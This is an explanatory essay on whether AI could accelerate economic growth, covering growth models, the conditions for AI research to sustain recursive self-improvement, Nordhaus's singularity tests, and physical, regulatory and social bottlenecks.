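Aghion, Jones and Jones also showed that gradual automation can produce ordinary growth. At an elasticity of 0.5, if firms automate 1% of the remaining tasks each year and displaced workers move to tasks not yet automated, output grows by about 2% a year in the long run. Automation never finishes, because firms automate only a fraction of the remaining tasks each year. On this view, AI could be the latest stage of a process that began with steam, and it might merely maintain the usual rate of growth.

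### The case for explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, reviewed the arguments about whether AI could speed up world economic growth about tenfold, a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

They think so mainly because AI would turn labor into something an economy can buy. Today, doubling factories without doubling workers yields less than twice the output, and higher income doesn't quickly produce more workers. If machines can be the workers, an economy can use its extra output to double both factories and workers. That would double output even without new ideas, and more researchers would produce more new ideas.

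Suppose such an economy reinvests a fixed share of its output, and its stock of machines grows by 10% a year. If research makes each machine 10% more productive, the same share of output buys 10% more machines, so the stock grows by 11% a year. The growth rate keeps rising as long as research keeps producing ideas that make the machines more productive.

Erdil and Besiroglu then considered nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and slow automation. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labor broadly, but that high confidence in it was not yet justified. Much of their uncertainty concerned how governments would respond and how much physical production would slow growth, and economic theory alone cannot answer either question.

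### When AI speeds up AI research

A narrower version of the argument is that if AI systems help researchers build better AI systems, each improvement can make the next one come sooner. This does not require robots or automated farms. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

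Good overlooked the possibility that improvements get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derived the condition under which progress would keep accelerating with no increase in researchers or computing power. They measure progress in algorithms by how much less computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. Their condition involves three quantities:

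- how much a rise in research effort improves the algorithms
- how much better algorithms improve the AI systems
- how much better AI systems add to research effort

The product of the three must exceed 1. For the first, they estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling the effort supports one more doubling of efficiency. For the second, they use Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

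To close the feedback loop, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, a gain of about 15% per point with continuous compounding. Nobody has measured the actual gain, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. When Anthropic released its coding tool in early 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that using its Claude models made them about four times as productive. Claude's score rose by 16 points between those dates, which implies a gain of about 9% per point.

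At 9%, a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by 48%, which raises efficiency by a further 48%. Each round is smaller than the last, and an initial doubling grows to about 2.3 doublings in total. The process then stops unless people add more researchers or computing power.

The inputs are uncertain enough to change the answer. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the required gain would fall to about 7% per point, so a gain of 9% would be enough.

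However, the 9% is probably too high. It relies on engineers' opinions of their own productivity, and technical workers in a wider survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. It also assumes that research is entirely human work. Another estimate in the paper puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training a model. At that share, a fourfold gain for the researchers would raise total research effort by only about 59%, or 3% per point. This is below even the lower threshold, so the finding that the loop has not been self-sustaining looks fairly reliable for the period since early 2025.

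But an average over that period could hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for its own coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In Anthropic's tests of research decisions, a Claude model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models.

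#### What could stop the loop

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and other work that did not go directly into a released model. If AI systems produced ten times as many ideas but the company had no more chips to test them on, progress might hardly speed up. Some improvements may also work only in very large models, so better algorithms would help little until companies had built bigger computers.

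Other improvements have limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Good training data could also run short. Any of these limits could make an acceleration temporary.

In a research note at METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists wrote that they did not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

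Even a lasting acceleration in AI research might do little for the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI systems can practice speeding up programs or proving theorems millions of times because a computer can quickly check the results, but it can't quickly check whether a company's new strategy was wise. AI might therefore improve quickly at coding and mathematics while medicine, construction and management change slowly, which would widen the gap between computing power and its social effects.

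### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus looked for signs in economic data that growth was about to accelerate. In his model, unlike in Restrepo's, computers replace labor easily but never perfectly. In his simulation, growth becomes extreme after about 70 years. Capital, which includes computers and other equipment, then takes nearly all income, but wages grow by 200% a year because people are still useful and everything else is abundant.

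The table shows the six tests in his revised draft of 2017. The last column gives the findings as of July 2026 from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which keeps three of the tests and adds others.

| Sign of a coming acceleration | Nordhaus's result | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labor (elasticity above 1) | Unclear, close to 1 | Not tracked |
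| Productivity growth rises | No | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises toward 100% | Yes, slowly | Still rising |
| The capital stock grows ever faster than output | No | Not tracked |
| Information technology takes over the capital stock | Yes, slowly | Still rising |
| Productivity surges in ways the statistics miss | No | Not tracked |

*Are we approaching the singularity?* lists two further tests. If a singularity were approaching, capital goods should become very cheap and wage growth should accelerate. But the prices of capital goods outside computing were falling slowly, and wage growth was slowing.

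For the two tests that came out positive, Nordhaus estimated how long an acceleration would take. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. The share had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that rate, it would reach 80% around 2100.

Nordhaus forecast by extending trends in a straight line, a method he called primitive and one poorly suited to a process that is supposed to accelerate. His tests are better at showing that an acceleration had not begun than at predicting when one might.

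How to interpret two of the tests also depends on which model is right. In Restrepo's model, wages level off even as output rises sharply, so slow wage growth wouldn't be evidence against an acceleration. The Stanford economists dropped the test that compares capital with output because they expect each machine to produce more and more once automation is widespread, which would make capital fall relative to output.

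The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated two of the twelve indicators it tracks as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral. It found no decisive evidence overall. Output growth and productivity growth were among the neutral indicators. Real interest rates, which should rise if people expect to be much richer soon, were rated mild, up from neutral in an earlier edition.

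The two strong ratings, for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in business assets, fit a slow shift from labor to capital, but they are not evidence that AI has sped it up. Both shares had been rising since before 2019. The method compares recent figures with the 2010 level of the earlier trend, so an old trend can earn a strong rating just by continuing.

### Replies from the physical and social world

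Nursing, carpentry and repairs require a body as well as intelligence. Restrepo's result depends on the assumption that computers can control machines to do such work. If AI mastered only cognitive work, the total gain in Jones and Tonetti's model would be about 19% to 50%. How fast robots improve may therefore matter more than further progress in chatbots.

Energy is a weaker objection in the long run because computers have become far more efficient. ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s, used about 55 watts for each calculation per second. A desktop computer in Nordhaus's comparison used 75 watts for 10 trillion calculations per second, so the energy needed per calculation had fallen by a factor of about 7 trillion. But efficiency helps only if it keeps pace with the growth in computing, and other production needs energy too. For now, companies need power plants and grid connections that take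 years to build. American electricity generation is growing only slightly faster than before, according to the Stanford tracker.

Governments and local residents can also slow AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects canceled over the last three years were worth $85 billion. That is about a tenth of what Furman estimates American companies now spend on data centers each year, and some of the companies whose projects were canceled may have built elsewhere. Rules on who may practice medicine or drive a truck could have larger effects, because they would limit what AI is allowed to do in the rest of the economy.

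#### Work that people want from people

Restrepo argues that enough computing power could make up for the missing human touch, even where customers may prefer a human therapist, teacher or waiter. He imagines a therapist program that matches the best experts in the world, has perfect information about the patient and is available at any hour. Few people would refuse a much better treatment for a sick child just because a machine provided it.

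His reply is convincing where people care mainly about the result, but less so where they also want a person to do the work. Fans still watch people play chess, although computers play far better. If customers always spent 20% of their income on services that only people could provide, labor's share of income could not fall below 20%, however powerful computers became.

Spending patterns give this objection some support. Nordhaus examined 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012 and found that the categories whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly shrinking share of total spending. The effect slowed growth in consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information services as a group were an exception, since their share rose while their prices fell.

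New kinds of work may also appear as fast as machines take over the old ones. Nordhaus accepts that this has happened in the past, but answers that truly superintelligent machines would also take over the job of automating tasks, and could learn new tasks faster than people invented them. A commenter at Overcoming Bias raised a different doubt, that much of the extra computing power might go into zero-sum contests between companies or countries.

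#### Earlier predictions of full automation

Hanson points out that earlier bursts of progress in automation also convinced many people that machines would soon do most jobs. Nordhaus's history of the subject gives examples. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes expected technology to leave his generation's grandchildren wondering how to fill their leisure. In 1965, Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and economics, wrote that computers would be able to do anything a man can do "in our time".

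This record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of dates. It is weaker evidence about whether full automation would transform growth, since machines never came close to full automation in those earlier periods. Simon expected productivity to keep rising without speeding up much, while Nordhaus thinks productivity growth would have accelerated greatly if Simon had been right about what computers could do.

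### What would change each side's mind

Skeptics should reconsider if output begins to rise with computing power in industries that hire no additional people. This will most likely appear first in software. In Demirer and colleagues' data, releases rose far less than the amount of code because people still had to check and package it. If releases and the use of new software started to rise as fast as the amount of code, the main evidence for a human bottleneck in software would be gone.

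A stronger sign would be machines that make more machines with almost no labor. The Stanford tracker measures the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to capital instead of workers across the whole supply chain. A share near 100% would mean the industry could expand without hiring. So far the share has been flat or slightly falling.

Those who expect explosive growth should reconsider if AI systems can do nearly every task in an industry and the people doing the remaining tasks collect a growing share of its income. In the example with 99% of tasks automated and an elasticity of 0.5, the share of income going to people doing the other 1% rises from 1% to 91% after ten doublings of computing power. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, labor's share falls toward zero. Pay in jobs that are hard to automate is therefore one of the most useful things to watch, if economists can separate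 AI's effect from that of ordinary worker shortages.

For AI research, the best evidence would come from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power, or at least asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each. If, with the supply of chips held constant, each new model sped up whole research projects by more than the required percentage, that would seriously weaken the skeptics' case on research. If the gain per point stayed well below the threshold even after AI systems were doing most of the coding and choosing most of the experiments, there would be little reason to expect the loop to sustain itself.
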